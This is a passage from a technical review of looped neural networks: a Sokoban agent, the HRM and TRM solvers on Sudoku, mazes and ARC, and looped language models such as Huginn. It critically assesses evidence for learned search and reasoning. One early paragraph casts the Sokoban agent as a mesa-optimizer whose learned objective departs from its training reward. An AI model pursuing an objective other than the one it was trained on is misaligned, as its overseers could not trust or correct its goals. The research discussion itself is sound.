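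In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search. They had found no sign that the network represented several plans at once, no separate values for different plans, and no correlation with the amount of work A* does. A probe predicted the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent was going to visit. Bush and colleagues studied how plans changed and instead described the process as an evaluative, bidirectional search.

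The 2025 study showed that the network does hold competing routes at the same time, and that an identifiable mechanism selects between them. Whether the network evaluates the routes is still disputed. Activation becomes negative where a route is blocked, which is a crude form of evaluation, but it doesn't fall as a route gets longer, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because the kernels extend each route only a few squares per iteration, so a short route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

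This process could still count as search. Breadth-first search also finds short routes by reaching the goal sooner, without assigning a value to each route. If search requires only competing candidates and a way to reject bad ones, the network searches. Whether it meets the 2024 definition depends on whether activation strength counts as a value.

Taufeeque and colleagues also present the agent as an example of a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. They interpret the path activations as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward by ignoring the cost of each step. The evidence that the network constructs and selects plans is strong, but the evidence that it represents an objective is weaker, because it rests on interpreting the same activations as both the plan and its value. Taufeeque and colleagues note that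 these activations differ from an ordinary value function in several ways, including built-in biases toward some directions.

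## Small recursive solvers of Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on easy problems and given hard ones only in testing. Since 2025, much of the work on repeated blocks has studied small networks that learn from about 1,000 very hard puzzles and then solve new puzzles of the same difficulty. More iterations often raise their scores, but the gain can come from better training or repeated attempts as well as from a longer computation.

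### An inner loop and an outer loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network (HRM) with 27 million weights, built from two small transformers. One of them, f_L, updates a fast hidden state z_L, and the other, f_H, updates a slow one, z_H. Both updates are simple to write down, with x standing for the encoded puzzle:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x), twice

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H), once

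In each outer step, the network runs this cycle twice and then reads an answer from z_H. It takes up to 16 outer steps on a puzzle, each starting from the slow state left by the previous one, for a total of up to 384 layers.

During training, the answer is scored and the weights are updated after every outer step. The state carries over to the next step, but errors are not traced back into earlier steps. This method is called deep supervision. Like progressive loss, it rewards improvement from whatever intermediate state the network has reached. An extra output is trained to signal when to halt, so training can move on once a puzzle is solved. On hard Sudokus, training used fewer than two outer steps per puzzle on average, while testing uses all 16.

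Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reduced this design to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single network f of only two layers. It keeps a current answer y and a working state z:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

Three such rounds make one outer step, and there are again at most 16 outer steps. A full run therefore passes through 672 layers, made by repeating the same two layers.

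### The scores and the developers' case

The Sudoku-Extreme benchmark has 1,000 training puzzles and 423,000 test puzzles. Maze-Hard has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing, each 30 × 30 cells with a shortest route of more than 110 steps. In ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the solver sees two or three pairs of colored grids that follow an unstated rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, and both allow two attempts. The table gives the published accuracy in percent.

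| Network | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

Wang and colleagues argue that such puzzles need depth. On Sudoku, their ordinary transformers improved with depth up to a point, but not with width. They say a plain recurrent network doesn't provide the needed depth because its state settles early and later iterations do nothing. In HRM, each update to the slow state changes where the fast state settles, so iterations stay useful for longer. They compare this to slow and fast rhythms in the brain and consider it suited to tasks that require search and backtracking. Their abstract calls the results on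 Sudoku and mazes nearly perfect with 1,000 examples, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies of 55.0 and 74.5 percent.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's TRM keeps HRM's loops but drops the comparison with the brain. HRM backpropagates through only the last two of the six network evaluations in an outer step, because it assumes the state has reached a fixed point by then. TRM backpropagates through the whole last round without this assumption, which raised its Sudoku accuracy from 56.5 to 87.4 percent. Two layers also did better than four, which reached 79.5 percent with fewer repeats to keep the depth similar. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that a tiny network overfits less on so little data, but acknowledges having no theory to support this. If this explanation is right, part of the benefit of repetition comes from having few weights rather than from the steps themselves.

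### A thousand puzzles become a million

The figure of 1,000 examples doesn't count the altered copies of training puzzles made by augmentation. TRM trains on 1,000 shuffled versions of each Sudoku, or about a million grids in total. It also trains on each maze in eight orientations and on 1,000 versions of each ARC task with changed colors, orientation or position.

A shuffled Sudoku looks different but has the same logic. If every 3 becomes a 7 and every 7 a 3, each deduction still holds. The million grids therefore contain only 1,000 different chains of deduction. Augmentation can teach the network that the digits are interchangeable, but not how to solve puzzles that need a new chain of deductions.

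HRM learned this only in part. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) gave it nine relabeled versions of each test puzzle, translated the answers back and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. Accuracy rose from 55.0 to 73.2 percent, so the network must often solve one version and fail another. This is some evidence that HRM did not learn a general procedure, but it isn't decisive, because a program that tries low digits before high ones also takes longer on some labelings. With a limit of 16 outer steps, such a program might finish one version and run out of steps on another.

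### Which parts of HRM produced the ARC score

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC benchmark, published its own tests of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The network scored 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score is lower than the previously published one, but not by enough to suggest that HRM had overfitted the public tasks.

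The two-speed design contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM in the same training setup, without any tuning. With one outer step, the two performed equally well.

The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one outer step to two in training added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Each of these results comes from a separately trained network, so they don't show what extra iterations do for a fixed set of weights.

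ARC Prize also ran that test. A network trained with up to 16 outer steps but allowed only one at test time scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. Both did the same amount of computation on each test grid, so the difference must come from the weights. Additional steps at test time helped less. On ARC, the outer loop therefore helps mainly by improving training, so its benefit is poor evidence that the network runs a procedure for longer.

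Augmentation also helped mostly during training. With 300 versions per task the score was close to its maximum, and with 30 it was within 4 percent of the maximum. HRM chooses its final answer by voting over the altered versions of a task, but using fewer versions in the vote lowered the score only slightly if the network had trained on many.

The ARC results should also be discounted because HRM must be trained on each task, so they can't show that it has a general method for new ones. HRM receives a test grid and an identifier for the task, without the task's example pairs, and must learn during training which rule goes with each identifier. It therefore can't attempt a task that was not in its training set, which includes the example pairs of the evaluation tasks but not their test answers. When the testers trained HRM on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, it still scored 31 percent, against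 41 percent with 560 other tasks added. ARC Prize concludes that training stores a small program for each task in the weights.

### Puzzles with one empty cell

Ren and Liu tested HRM on Sudokus much easier than those in training, whereas such tests usually use harder ones. They took completed grids and blanked out either one row or a single cell. A person solves the single-cell puzzle by looking for the missing digit.

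HRM stayed on the correct answer in only about 75 percent of such puzzles. Often it had the answer after one or two outer steps and then changed it. In rarer cases it never found the answer, even with one cell to fill. The architecture does not protect the given digits, so the network can overwrite those too.

No standard Sudoku algorithm makes these errors. Backtracking, or elimination of impossible digits, finishes a one-blank puzzle immediately. The network failed because it never saw such puzzles in training, but the failure still shows that its method was narrower than the rules of Sudoku, which determine the missing digit. Mazes with loops were also absent from training, but they differ because a maze can have several routes, with nothing to determine which one to mark.

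Ren and Liu blame the training, which rewards every outer step for solving a very hard puzzle at once. The network practices on nearly finished grids only when its own earlier steps happen to produce them. To fix this, they added a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, the network no longer drifted away from correct answers, and accuracy on the hard test puzzles rose to 59.9 percent.

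### Guessing or refining

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly with each outer step. Ren and Liu found that on a single puzzle, the error instead drops quickly at first and then stays level for many steps. On some puzzles it then falls to zero within a step or two, and on others it never does. In some of these failures, the hidden state settles on a fixed point that corresponds to a wrong grid. At one such point, rows, columns and boxes had fewer repeated digits than in the surrounding states, and the number of repeats had to rise slightly on the way to the correct solution.

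They conclude that HRM guesses, moving to the first fixed point it comes near, whether or not it is correct. They cite the gains from voting as supporting evidence, arguing that someone who reasons through a problem has less need of extra attempts.

Each "guess" must take a good deal of computation, because digits picked at random would almost never fill dozens of blank cells correctly. A sudden finish is also weak evidence against deduction. In many hard Sudokus, the rest of the grid follows easily from one crucial digit, so a human solver's progress would show a plateau and a jump too. The false fixed points are better evidence for Ren and Liu's view, since a sound procedure would not stop on a grid that breaks the rules.

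*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion. Over 16 outer steps, HRM and two recurrent transformers came steadily closer to the correct Sudoku grid, while networks that don't refine a hidden state stayed more than 30 cells away from it. One of the recurrent transformers, which has no division into fast and slow states, slightly outperformed HRM. Freezing HRM's slow state from early in the run onward lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, and freezing it later did less harm. Rodrigues and Kang describe the process as iterative refinement that takes the constraints into account.

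Averaging over puzzles explains much of the disagreement. If each puzzle's error drops suddenly but at a different step, the average error declines smoothly, as Ren and Liu reported. The freezing experiment shows that later steps contribute, but not that they do so gradually.

Other results in the same study make it less likely that the network stores a line of deduction. Linear probes could read rule violations and similar properties from the hidden state with about 90 percent accuracy, but removing the directions they used did no more damage than removing random directions. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, edits based on probes redirected the plan. When Rodrigues and Kang inserted the slow state from another Sudoku, HRM's output shifted toward that puzzle and overwrote some of the given digits.

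On mazes, the route was mostly in place after the first update, so there was little refinement to study. Ren and Liu likewise found that HRM nearly always solves a maze within the first few outer steps or not at all, and that most failures come from instability late in the run.

### Running longer or starting again

Extra test-time computation can be used to continue one run or to start several. Only continuing a run could show that the network has learned a procedure that needs more steps. *Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) compared the two uses on the same trained TRM networks.

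The simplest of these tests let every run continue, without noise or selection. On 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, TRM solved 85.9 percent after the usual 16 outer steps and 92.8 percent after 64, including every puzzle it had solved by step 16. On five kinds of puzzle from Pencil Puzzle Bench, tripling the steps changed accuracy from 68.8 to 68.2 percent, with about as many puzzles lost as gained.

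Illouz then used TRM's halting output, which estimates whether the current answer is right, to identify runs that needed more time. On Sudoku-Extreme it flagged 140 of the 141 failures and no correct answers. Continuing the flagged runs for up to 16 more blocks of 16 steps solved 74 percent of the original failures, compared with 16 percent of those on Pencil Puzzle Bench. Most of TRM's errors on these Sudokus therefore came from runs that stopped too early. Those runs can't have reached exact fixed points, because a network without randomness never leaves one.

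The alternative is to try again from a different start, because TRM is deterministic and an identical restart would fail the same way. Illouz replaced either the answer state y or the working state z with random numbers at the empty cells. The table gives the percentage of the original failures that each method solved.

| Method | Sudoku-Extreme, 16 retries | Sudoku-Extreme, 64 retries | Pencil Puzzle Bench, 16 retries | Pencil Puzzle Bench, 64 retries |
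|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 74 | 82 | 16 | 20 |
| Restart with random z | 79 | 85 | 21 | 27 |
| Restart with random y | 88 | 96 | 40 | 54 |

With up to 64 restarts from random answers, overall accuracy reached 99.4 percent on Sudoku-Extreme and 85.6 percent on Pencil Puzzle Bench. Because only rejected puzzles are retried, the average computation per puzzle was about two times that of a standard run on Sudoku-Extreme and seven times on Pencil Puzzle Bench. An earlier method that adds noise to z at every step scored lower, even with 100 runs per puzzle.

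These results are impressive as puzzle solving but weaker as evidence that the networks have learned an algorithm. As with Huang and colleagues' results with many random starts, extra attempts with selection could explain the gains, except for the rise from 85.9 to 92.8 percent in uninterrupted runs. Even a long uninterrupted run may amount to a series of attempts, if the state drifts until it happens to come near the right solution.

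Jolicoeur-Martineau suggested that TRM's z works like a chain of thought, and that without it the network would forget how it had reached its answer. But when Illouz randomized z in the middle of a run, one outer step later it again closely resembled the z of an undisturbed run (a cosine similarity of 0.83). The network seems to recompute much of z from the puzzle and the current answer, y. This fits repeated repair of a candidate grid better than it fits a backtracking search, which has to keep a record of what it has already tried. TRM could still keep such a record in y, which holds 512 numbers for every cell and needs very few of them to encode a digit.

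### Layers in random order

*Random Recursive Models* (Mohamud and Ravanelli, October 2026) removes the fixed order of layers. The model has a pool of learned layers, usually two. At each step it draws one at random, with equal probability and independently of earlier draws, and applies it to the hidden state. Each puzzle gets its own draws, in both training and testing. The experimenter sets the number of steps, and nothing else in a basic run is random. With two layers and 16 steps, there are 65,536 possible orders.

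Under this scheme, no layer can specialize in a fixed place in the sequence, because each may come up at any point or not at all. Extra steps may therefore be safer, for much the same reason as with progressive loss. The random order makes a learned schedule less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the hidden state could still contain a count of steps.

On Maze-Hard, a model trained with 16 steps solved 82.9 percent of the mazes when run for 16 steps and 87.1 percent when run for 24. On Sudoku-Extreme, raising the number of steps within each outer step from 21 to 32 improved accuracy from 87.2 to 89.2 percent. Neither gain involved several runs or a selection rule, so both are evidence that the extra iterations themselves improve the model's answers.

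Running for longer did not reliably help on other tasks. Accuracy stayed level or fell on CIFAR-10, a test of classifying small photographs by subject. It did not improve steadily on Zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house, and did not improve on ARC-AGI-1 between 15 and 21 steps. The ARC model scored 45.8 percent with only two outer steps, close to the 47.4 percent it scored with the 32 used in training. This agrees with the finding on HRM that repetition helps on ARC mostly through its effect on training.

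The contribution of the random order itself is less clear. Models with one layer, which have no order to randomize, did worse than models with two, but they also had fewer weights. A better comparison randomized the order of TRM's two layers and changed nothing else, which raised its Sudoku score from 87.6 to 89.2 percent. The reported spread comes from repeated tests of one trained network, so it doesn't show how much the difference would vary if both models were retrained.

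### Best results as of October 2026

The highest scores on very hard Sudokus come from running a model many times and selecting among the results. Huang and colleagues report 99.8 percent with 128 random starts, and Mohamud and Ravanelli report 99.5 percent with 100 noisy runs on a sample of 1,000 puzzles. The best score for a single continued run is 97.4 percent, which Illouz reports for a model that runs for up to 64 extra blocks and stops as soon as the halting output accepts the answer.

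On Maze-Hard, Ren and Liu reached 93.3 percent in early 2026 by voting across ten saved copies of HRM and across mazes with the start and end swapped. Nearly all of the gain from voting came from the saved copies. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) lists 93.1 percent for a network called the Attractor Model.

Among the small solvers discussed here, the random-order model has the highest score on ARC-AGI-1, at 47.4 percent, and TRM still has the highest on ARC-AGI-2, with 7.8 percent from October 2025. These scores are high for 7 million weights, but larger systems were already well ahead then. Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison includes a system built on the language model Grok 4 that scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

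### Hard for people, familiar to the network

Networks that solved 59 × 59 mazes after training on much smaller ones give stronger evidence of a learned algorithm than HRM and TRM, which trained on Sudoku-Extreme puzzles as hard as the ones in the test. This is true even though most people can't solve those Sudokus, while almost anyone with some patience can trace a route through a maze of that size.

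When test puzzles are as hard as training puzzles, the test requires only computation that training has already rewarded. We would then expect a high score after 16 outer steps from either a scalable algorithm or a collection of rules that works only for this range of puzzles. The network can't have memorized the answers, because the 423,000 test puzzles are new. But the test can't show whether the method still works when a puzzle needs more steps than any in training, which is what easy-to-hard experiments measure. HRM's errors on nearly complete grids make it a serious possibility that the network learned such a limited collection of rules, at least for networks trained only on hard puzzles.

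The gains from longer runs are better evidence, but they too were measured on puzzles about as hard as those in training. They would be stronger evidence if the puzzles that TRM solved late in a run were also the ones that require the most backtracking from a search program. A direct test would be to train these solvers on easy Sudokus and test them on hard ones, as *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* did with its own networks.

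## Language models with a repeated block

Some language models also repeat a block of layers, and their scores on many tests rise with the number of iterations. In Huginn, an openly released example, this rise is much weaker evidence of a learned algorithm than it was in the maze networks. Most of the rise occurs within the range of iterations used in training, and researchers who examined the model's internals found little sign of step-by-step reasoning. Small models trained from scratch on one multi-step task behave more like the maze networks.

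### Reasoning in hidden states and in words

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can do more steps of computation by writing out intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the model runs through its layers many times while writing a long solution.

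A repeated block adds steps before the model writes anything. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls this a "vertical" chain of thought, because the computation gets deeper while the text stays the same length. The intermediate results stay in the hidden state as arrays of numbers, so they don't have to fit into words, but people can't read them directly.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights, on about 800 billion tokens. For a text x and r iterations, it computes

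e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

Here P has two layers, the repeated block R has four, and C has two. The output p gives a probability for every possible next token. The first state, s₀, is random, and the block receives the encoded text e at every iteration, as with recall. With 32 iterations, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

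During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations at random, averaging about 32, and traced errors back through only the last eight. They hoped that a model with few weights and a lot of computation would learn general strategies instead of memorizing.

### Which scores rise, and where they level off

The table shows Huginn's accuracy, in percent, on four multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles.

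| Test | Random guessing | 4 iterations | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 25 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |

The most striking gain was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, it solved none of them with one iteration and 34.8 percent with 32. This gain combines written reasoning with reasoning through iteration, because the model runs its iterations again for every token it writes.

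The number of iterations after which scores leveled off depended on the prompt as well as the test. On a harder set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 iterations if the prompt contained no solved examples. With one example, it improved until about 20 iterations, and with 25 to 50 examples, it improved until 32. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the model uses more iterations when it has more information to process.

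The paper's result on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, is hard to interpret. The paper describes performance as nearly at its peak after 8 iterations, but reports scores of 45.1 percent at 8 iterations and 65.2 percent at 32. One score may be corrected for answer length and the other not. Until someone clears this up, the jump is poor evidence that more iterations help.

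A larger problem is that Huginn rarely ran for as few as four iterations in training. Stopping it there is like removing most of the layers from an ordinary deep network, which would also lower its scores. Huginn's improvement from 4 to 32 iterations therefore isn't comparable to the maze networks' improvement beyond their training depth.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that passes through the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, it solved 1.8 percent of the word problems with written reasoning, while Huginn solved 9.0 percent after the same number of tokens. But the single-pass version computes only 8 layers and Huginn computes 132, so the comparison mainly shows that depth helps.

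In *LoopVL*, Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit in a model that answers questions about images. Its language part repeats 32 different layers for a total of 128 layer calls. It scored 63.5 percent on the MMStar test, compared with 55.3 percent for a model that runs 32 layers once and 61.3 percent for a 78-layer model that took more computation to train. As with HRM's outer loop, this compares separately trained models, not one model run for longer.

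### Looking for intermediate results

If Huginn reasons step by step in its hidden state, its intermediate results should appear there before its answers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* with short arithmetic questions such as 2 × 3 + 1, for which a model might first compute 6 and then 7. They instructed Huginn to give only the final answer and ran it for 16 iterations.

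Two methods converted the hidden states into ranked lists of tokens. The logit lens applies only the model's final conversion from numbers to tokens, while the coda lens first sends the state through Huginn's last two layers. If the model computed 6 first, the token "6" should reach the top of the list in early iterations and "7" in later ones.

Lu and colleagues found no such order in the 67 suitable questions that Huginn answered correctly. Both tokens rose quickly in the first few iterations, with the final answer generally ahead. Around iteration 6, the two briefly changed places in most examples. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not investigate further.

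The two methods also gave different readings of the same hidden state. After the block's fourth layer, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. After the first layer, only the logit lens produced digits. Either method could therefore miss intermediate results that are present, and Lu and colleagues say they have not ruled out hidden reasoning.

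The test could also have missed a two-step calculation because each iteration contains four layers, so both steps might fit into one or two iterations with no visible delay between them. It also covered only the last token's position. Huginn could have computed the 6 at an earlier position, right after "2 × 3", and then used it at the end.

The scores are consistent with the search results, though. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1 percent of the GSM8K problems with 4 iterations and 4.9 percent with 32. Its accuracy then stayed between 4.6 and 4.9 percent through 256 iterations. With written reasoning, it solved 25 percent when answers had to follow a strict format and 38 percent when the format rule was looser. On these problems, adding hidden iterations improved accuracy much less than writing out the steps did.

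*Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025), as summarized in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, reports a more favorable result for Huginn. The sequences of hidden states that led to right answers differed measurably from those that led to wrong ones. This difference could help detect errors, but it doesn't show that the states contain steps of reasoning, since a model's states could also differ when it simply recognizes a familiar problem.

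### Frozen answers and moving states

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* applied the measurements it had used on small networks to Huginn. It tracked the hidden states of 2,585 tokens from seven kinds of task. None settled, and the states kept moving just as fast even after the answer had stopped changing. Huginn rescales its hidden state at every iteration, which keeps the state's size roughly constant but wouldn't by itself stop the state from settling.

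Geiping and colleagues, by contrast, report that many tokens converge to a fixed point, while others circle or drift steadily in one direction. They measured each state's distance from the same run's state at iteration 128. That distance is necessarily zero at iteration 128, even if the state keeps moving afterward, so it can make convergence look more complete than it is. The two studies also used different prompts, and their disagreement remains unresolved.

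Huginn also took no longer to reach its final answer on harder questions. When it had to give the last digit of a calculation, its answer stopped changing after a median of 12, 12, 10 and 12 iterations for numbers of one, two, three and four digits. This is only weak evidence that Huginn has not learned a procedure, because the last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the numbers. Questions that require a chain of steps are a better test. On these, accuracy fell from 72 to 40 and then 23 percent as the chains grew longer, but the answer still stopped changing at about the same iteration.

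Extra iterations also turned correct answers into wrong ones. On questions about carrying in addition, Huginn scored 31 percent with 4 iterations, 69 percent with 8 and zero with 32 or more. It copied digits best with 2 iterations and failed completely with 4 or more. In long runs, it gave the same wrong token for every question. A rule that stops when the answer stops changing can't detect this failure. Such a rule scored 56 percent on the carry questions, while the best fixed number of iterations scored 74 percent.

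These failures are surprising because Huginn was trained with an average of 32 iterations and, at that number, solves a third of the word problems with written reasoning. The tests used only 304 prompts, contained no solved examples and scored a single token. If the wrong token was a common way to begin a longer reply, part of the collapse could be due to the answer format rather than a loss of arithmetic ability.

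### A repair that adds no ability

The same researchers then tried to make long runs safe. They added a small set of trainable weights to the repeated block and penalized the distance between the state after many iterations and the original model's state after eight:

loss = ‖z(x, r) − z₀(x, 8)‖ / ‖z₀(x, 8)‖

Here z₀ is the original model's state, z is the modified model's state, and r is a random number between 16 and 128. Training used two simple tasks, finding the smallest digit and finding the first letter. It did not require the correct answers to these tasks.

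Accuracy on digit copying, which was not among the training tasks, rose from zero to 100 percent at 128 iterations in all ten training runs. Accuracy on repeating a letter rose from zero to 51 percent. Accuracy on carry questions leveled off at about 60 percent, but the answers hardly depended on the question, so the researchers count this as stability, not restored arithmetic.

No number of iterations made the repaired model perform better than the original did at its best. We would expect this from the loss, which trains the block to stay near the state it had reached after eight iterations. Later iterations therefore do less harm but can compute little that is new.

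Pointer chasing, a task that cannot be solved without many steps, gave a clearer negative result. The model has to follow a chain of links among ten items. Huginn stayed at chance even after the researchers trained its block directly on this task, and more iterations never helped. The fixed-point objective that had worked in small networks also failed, and when they used it alone, Huginn gave the same answer to every input. All of this evidence comes from one fairly weak model. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) left two harder benchmarks out of its tests of Huginn because the model scores near chance on them.

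### Following chains of facts

Small transformers can learn to use a repeated block for multi-step questions when their training consists of little else. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* gives the example of naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", for which the model must first retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer may store the second fact only in its early layers, which have already run by the time it retrieves "John Lennon". Repeating the block runs the same layers again, so the model can then retrieve the second fact.

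The researchers tested this on invented facts, some of which appeared in training only by themselves, never in a two-step question. Ordinary transformers could not combine these facts however long they trained, while looped ones eventually could. The intermediate result became readable at the position of the first relation ("performer") before the answer appeared at the position of the second relation. Lu and colleagues examined only the last position, so they would have missed a result stored at an earlier one.

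In another experiment, the questions chained together up to 12 facts about 200 entities. Models trained with eight iterations did poorly on longer chains when they ran for eight iterations, but followed chains of up to 19 facts when they ran for more. Models trained with six iterations reached only 14 facts. With ten possible relations at each step, there are 10¹⁹ possible 19-step chains from each entity, so the models can't have memorized the answers.

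As the model ran for more iterations, the correct answer's lead over the closest competing answer grew, peaked and then shrank, for short chains as well as long ones. Varying the number of iterations in training slowed this decline. Feeding the question back in at every iteration, known as recall, did not stop it, although recall had been essential in the maze networks.

An earlier version of the experiment seemed much more impressive because models trained on chains of up to 40 facts answered questions with chains of 80. The researchers then replaced hidden states one at a time with states from a different question, and found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. The models had learned this shortcut because several entities in the data could share, for example, an employer, so after many such steps nearly every starting point led to the same place.

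To block this shortcut, the researchers made every relation a permutation, so different starting entities always lead to different results. The 19-step result comes from this stricter version. A depth curve alone would have made the 80-step models look better, just as larger mazes without loops made networks that only fill dead ends look better.

### Keeping track of swaps

In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to track colored balls as five people swap them. The model sees the starting arrangement and a list of swaps, and must give the final arrangement. The training examples had 2 to 10 swaps, and the model ran for one iteration per swap. The table shows how often one model got all five balls right when it ran for more iterations per swap.

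| Iterations per swap | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.25 | 98.9% | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 | 98.8% | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 24.4% | 0.0% |

A moderate number of extra iterations helped on problems with 20 to 40 swaps, and a larger number helped less. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that the model refines its answer repeatedly instead of processing exactly one swap per iteration. The figures come from a single training run, but the researchers report similar patterns in other versions of the model.

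On the longest lists, the model did no better than random guessing, which would be right once in 120 tries. Tripling the number of iterations made no difference, so too few iterations can't be the reason. Longer lists also make the input longer, so the model may have failed to handle the length of the text rather than the number of steps. Movahedi and colleagues built a looped transformer for a similar task that handled sequences four times as long as those in training, so this isn't a limit of looped transformers in general.

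The way Jung and colleagues presented the swaps also made a large difference. In one version, each swap was a single token, and in another it was a short sentence. When the model received the position of every token, it scored 100 percent with both versions on lists of the training length. On 11 to 19 swaps, it scored 18.0 percent with single tokens and 0.3 percent with sentences. Without position information, it reached 90.6 percent with single tokens but did not learn the task with sentences.

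### Why general text may be different

Many questions in general text, such as those about science facts, need few serial steps. Huginn's score on SciQ, a test of science facts, stopped rising after 16 iterations. On another science test, giving Huginn a relevant fact with each question raised its score from 38.2 to 49.2 percent, so some of its errors came from missing knowledge that more iterations could not supply. But word problems and pointer chasing need several steps, and extra iterations hardly helped there either.

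The training objective is a more promising explanation. Huginn learned to predict the next token, and when a calculation is written out, the next token is usually only a small step ahead. A model can predict such text well without doing a long calculation in its hidden state. The models that followed facts and swaps were trained only on the final answer, so they had to do every step internally.

Huginn's training also traced errors back through only eight iterations, which may make it hard to learn a procedure that runs for longer. Zhou and colleagues found that tracing errors through only some of the iterations harmed learning in their looped transformers. Geiping and colleagues found that a fixed limit of eight worked as well in small models as a limit chosen at random, but that comparison doesn't show whether tracing errors through the whole run would work better.

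The training data probably matter too. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, one model needed 1.3 million training updates before it could handle new four-step chains, and then learned chains of up to 19 steps with little further training. General text is unlikely to offer such concentrated practice on one kind of problem. It is also written in sentences, and Jung and colleagues' results suggest that this alone can prevent a model from extending what it has learned to longer inputs.

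A lack of suitable examples can't fully explain why Huginn failed at pointer chasing even after direct training on it. But that training started from a finished model, whose block may already have become unsuited to the task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train several models of Huginn's design from scratch, removing the written steps from a different share of the calculations in each model's training text. If the objective is the main obstacle, the models that see fewer written steps should gain more from extra iterations.

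### Commercial models

None of these studies identifies a leading commercial model that uses hidden recurrence. This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, because companies rarely publish the full architecture of their leading models.

One reason a company might avoid repeating a block is the extra time and memory it takes. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), every additional loop delays the output by a full pass through the block. Standard methods also store separate records of the earlier text for each loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops. But Huginn could reuse the same four storage slots for all its iterations without scoring lower on a test of conversation. Written reasoning also takes up memory. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, the stored records for 64 written tokens took two to three times as much memory as the whole repeated block.

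If a company deployed such a model, outsiders would struggle to study its reasoning. They could not read the intermediate steps as text, and Lu and colleagues' two methods gave conflicting readings even with full access to Huginn's hidden states. To draw a depth curve, outsiders would also need the company to let them control the number of iterations.
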